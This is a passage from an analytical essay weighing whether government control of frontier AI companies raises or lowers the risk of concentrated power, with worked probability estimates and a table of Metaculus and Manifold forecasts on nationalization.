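Altman says the 5% stake that OpenAI has offered the US government would let Americans share in the gains from AI. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, Sebastian Mallaby mentions other possible motives, including winning over the public or the government, befriending Trump and securing contracts. If so, the company and the government would be exchanging favors, rather than the government seizing a stake.

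The two-way count has no category for officials and executives escaping the usual checks together. One analyst might count that outcome as private concentration and another as state concentration. An analyst who included it in both would count it twice, so if the 4% and the 15% both included the same 3 points for this outcome, the total with control would be 16%, not 19%. Leaving it out of both would make the total too low.

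Mixed control should have its own category, with the other two kept for cases in which one side holds power alone. Suppose the original figures covered only those cases, and the chance of unchecked mixed control is 1% without state control and 9% with it. The total risk then rises from 25% to 26% without state control and from 19% to 28% with it, so state control now increases the risk. With these figures, state control reduces the total only if it raises the chance of unchecked mixed control by less than 6 percentage points.

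Mixed control could well rise that much, because soft nationalization leaves the executives in place. AT&T's managers also stayed on during the wartime takeover, and the company came out closer to a monopoly. This arrangement is dangerous if officials and executives both benefit from hiding things from everyone else, but they can check each other if they distrust each other, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in 2026.

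An outsider could test whether the government and the AI companies are still independent of each other by asking whether either had recently refused the other something important and survived. Companies that never refuse are probably under state control, and officials who never refuse have probably lost control of the companies. If neither side ever refuses, they may have the same interests, and an audit of one by the other would be worth little.

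### Fast progress and a weak government

The private risk of 20% is a guess about whether one company will get far ahead and the government will fail to check it. Multiplying the chances of these two events gives the right answer only if the events are independent, which they almost certainly are not.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI progress is fast enough to put one company far ahead, and a 40% chance that the government is too slow or weak to check it. If the two were independent, the risk of a company gaining unchecked power would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But fast progress gives officials less time to understand a model or write a rule. If the government failed in 70% of the fast cases, the risk would be 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. The government's overall failure rate would still be 40% if it failed in 20% of the slow cases, because 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. A forecaster could therefore get both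 40% figures right and still estimate the risk at 16% when it is 28%.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. A fast jump that everyone sees might frighten officials into acting, as the reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards did within days. If the government failed in only 20% of the fast cases, the private risk would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, half the independent estimate. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the public and officials see the jump. The 28% estimate is more likely to apply if a company uses the model only to speed up its own research.

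Fast progress affects the state's side as well. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, how much the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the advance. Officials who took over a company that was years ahead would gain far more power than officials who took over one a month ahead, so a single value of *S*₁ can't represent both cases. An estimate should calculate separate totals for fast and slow progress, then average them, weighted by the probability of each.

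Comparing countries that took control with countries that didn't would be misleading, because governments are most likely to step in after the most dangerous jumps. The countries that took control might therefore end up with more concentrated power than the others even if stepping in had helped. A fair comparison would be between what happened under state control and what would have happened after the same jump without it.

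A more competent government lowers both the private risk, by regulating the companies better, and the state risk, by keeping its own project more accountable. State control may therefore be safest in countries where it is least needed because the companies are already well regulated.

### Public forecasts of nationalization

Forecasting sites have asked how likely the government is to take control of AI companies, though few people have answered. On Metaculus, where users submit probabilities, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) lists separate figures for "soft" and "hard" nationalization. Only two people had forecast by November 2025. The table gives figures from early 2025 and December 2025 for Manifold, where people trade on outcomes with play money.

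| Question | Site | Date of figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company before January 1, 2030 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 75% |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company before January 1, 2030 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 40% |
| "Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?" | Manifold | January and February 2025 | 42% |
| "Will the US or UK nationalize any frontier AI labs by 2035?" | Manifold | January and February 2025 | 44%, then 45% |
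| OpenAI nationalized, or the Defense Production Act applied to it, by mid-2030 | Manifold | January and February 2025 | 32%, then 31% |
| US government owns at least 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or xAI "by 2026" | Manifold | December 2025 | 10% |

All of these figures predate the events of 2026. Manifold's figures also fit together poorly. Adding Britain and five more years to the question about American labs should raise the probability noticeably, but it was only two or three points higher. Different people may have traded on each question, and traders using play money have little reason to correct a mismatch.

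Metaculus also gives the probability of hard nationalization for individual companies, with 12% for OpenAI, 11% each for xAI and Anthropic, 3% for Google DeepMind and 16% for any other frontier company. These add up to 53%, while the probability for at least one company is 40%, which suggests that a hard nationalization would cover about 1.3 of the five entries on average. The two forecasters seem to have expected the government to take one company rather than merge the leading ones, as Aschenbrenner predicts. With so few forecasters, though, this may only reflect how they filled in the list.

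Forecasts of nationalization also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* counts a new government project that becomes the country's leading AI lab, but not a relationship that merely resembles the one between the government and its military contractors. Aschenbrenner compares the project he predicts to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so his prediction could come true and the question could still resolve against nationalization.

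Manifold's equity question, *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, had very few traders, and "by 2026" could mean the start or the end of the year. No stake of that size was known in early December 2026. But the 10% figure came before Trump said in June that the government might take stakes and before OpenAI's offer became public, so it mainly reflects how likely a few traders thought such a deal was a year earlier.

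None of these forecasts can serve directly as *c* in the worked estimate, because they do not assume that a jump happens first. If the Metaculus figures are used anyway with the original illustrative risks, a 40% chance of control gives a total of 22.6%, and a 75% chance gives 20.5%. If the state risk under control is 25%, the totals are 26.6% and 28%. Raising the state risk from 15% to 25% changes the total more than switching between the two forecasts does. No public forecast was found of how a government would use the power it had taken.
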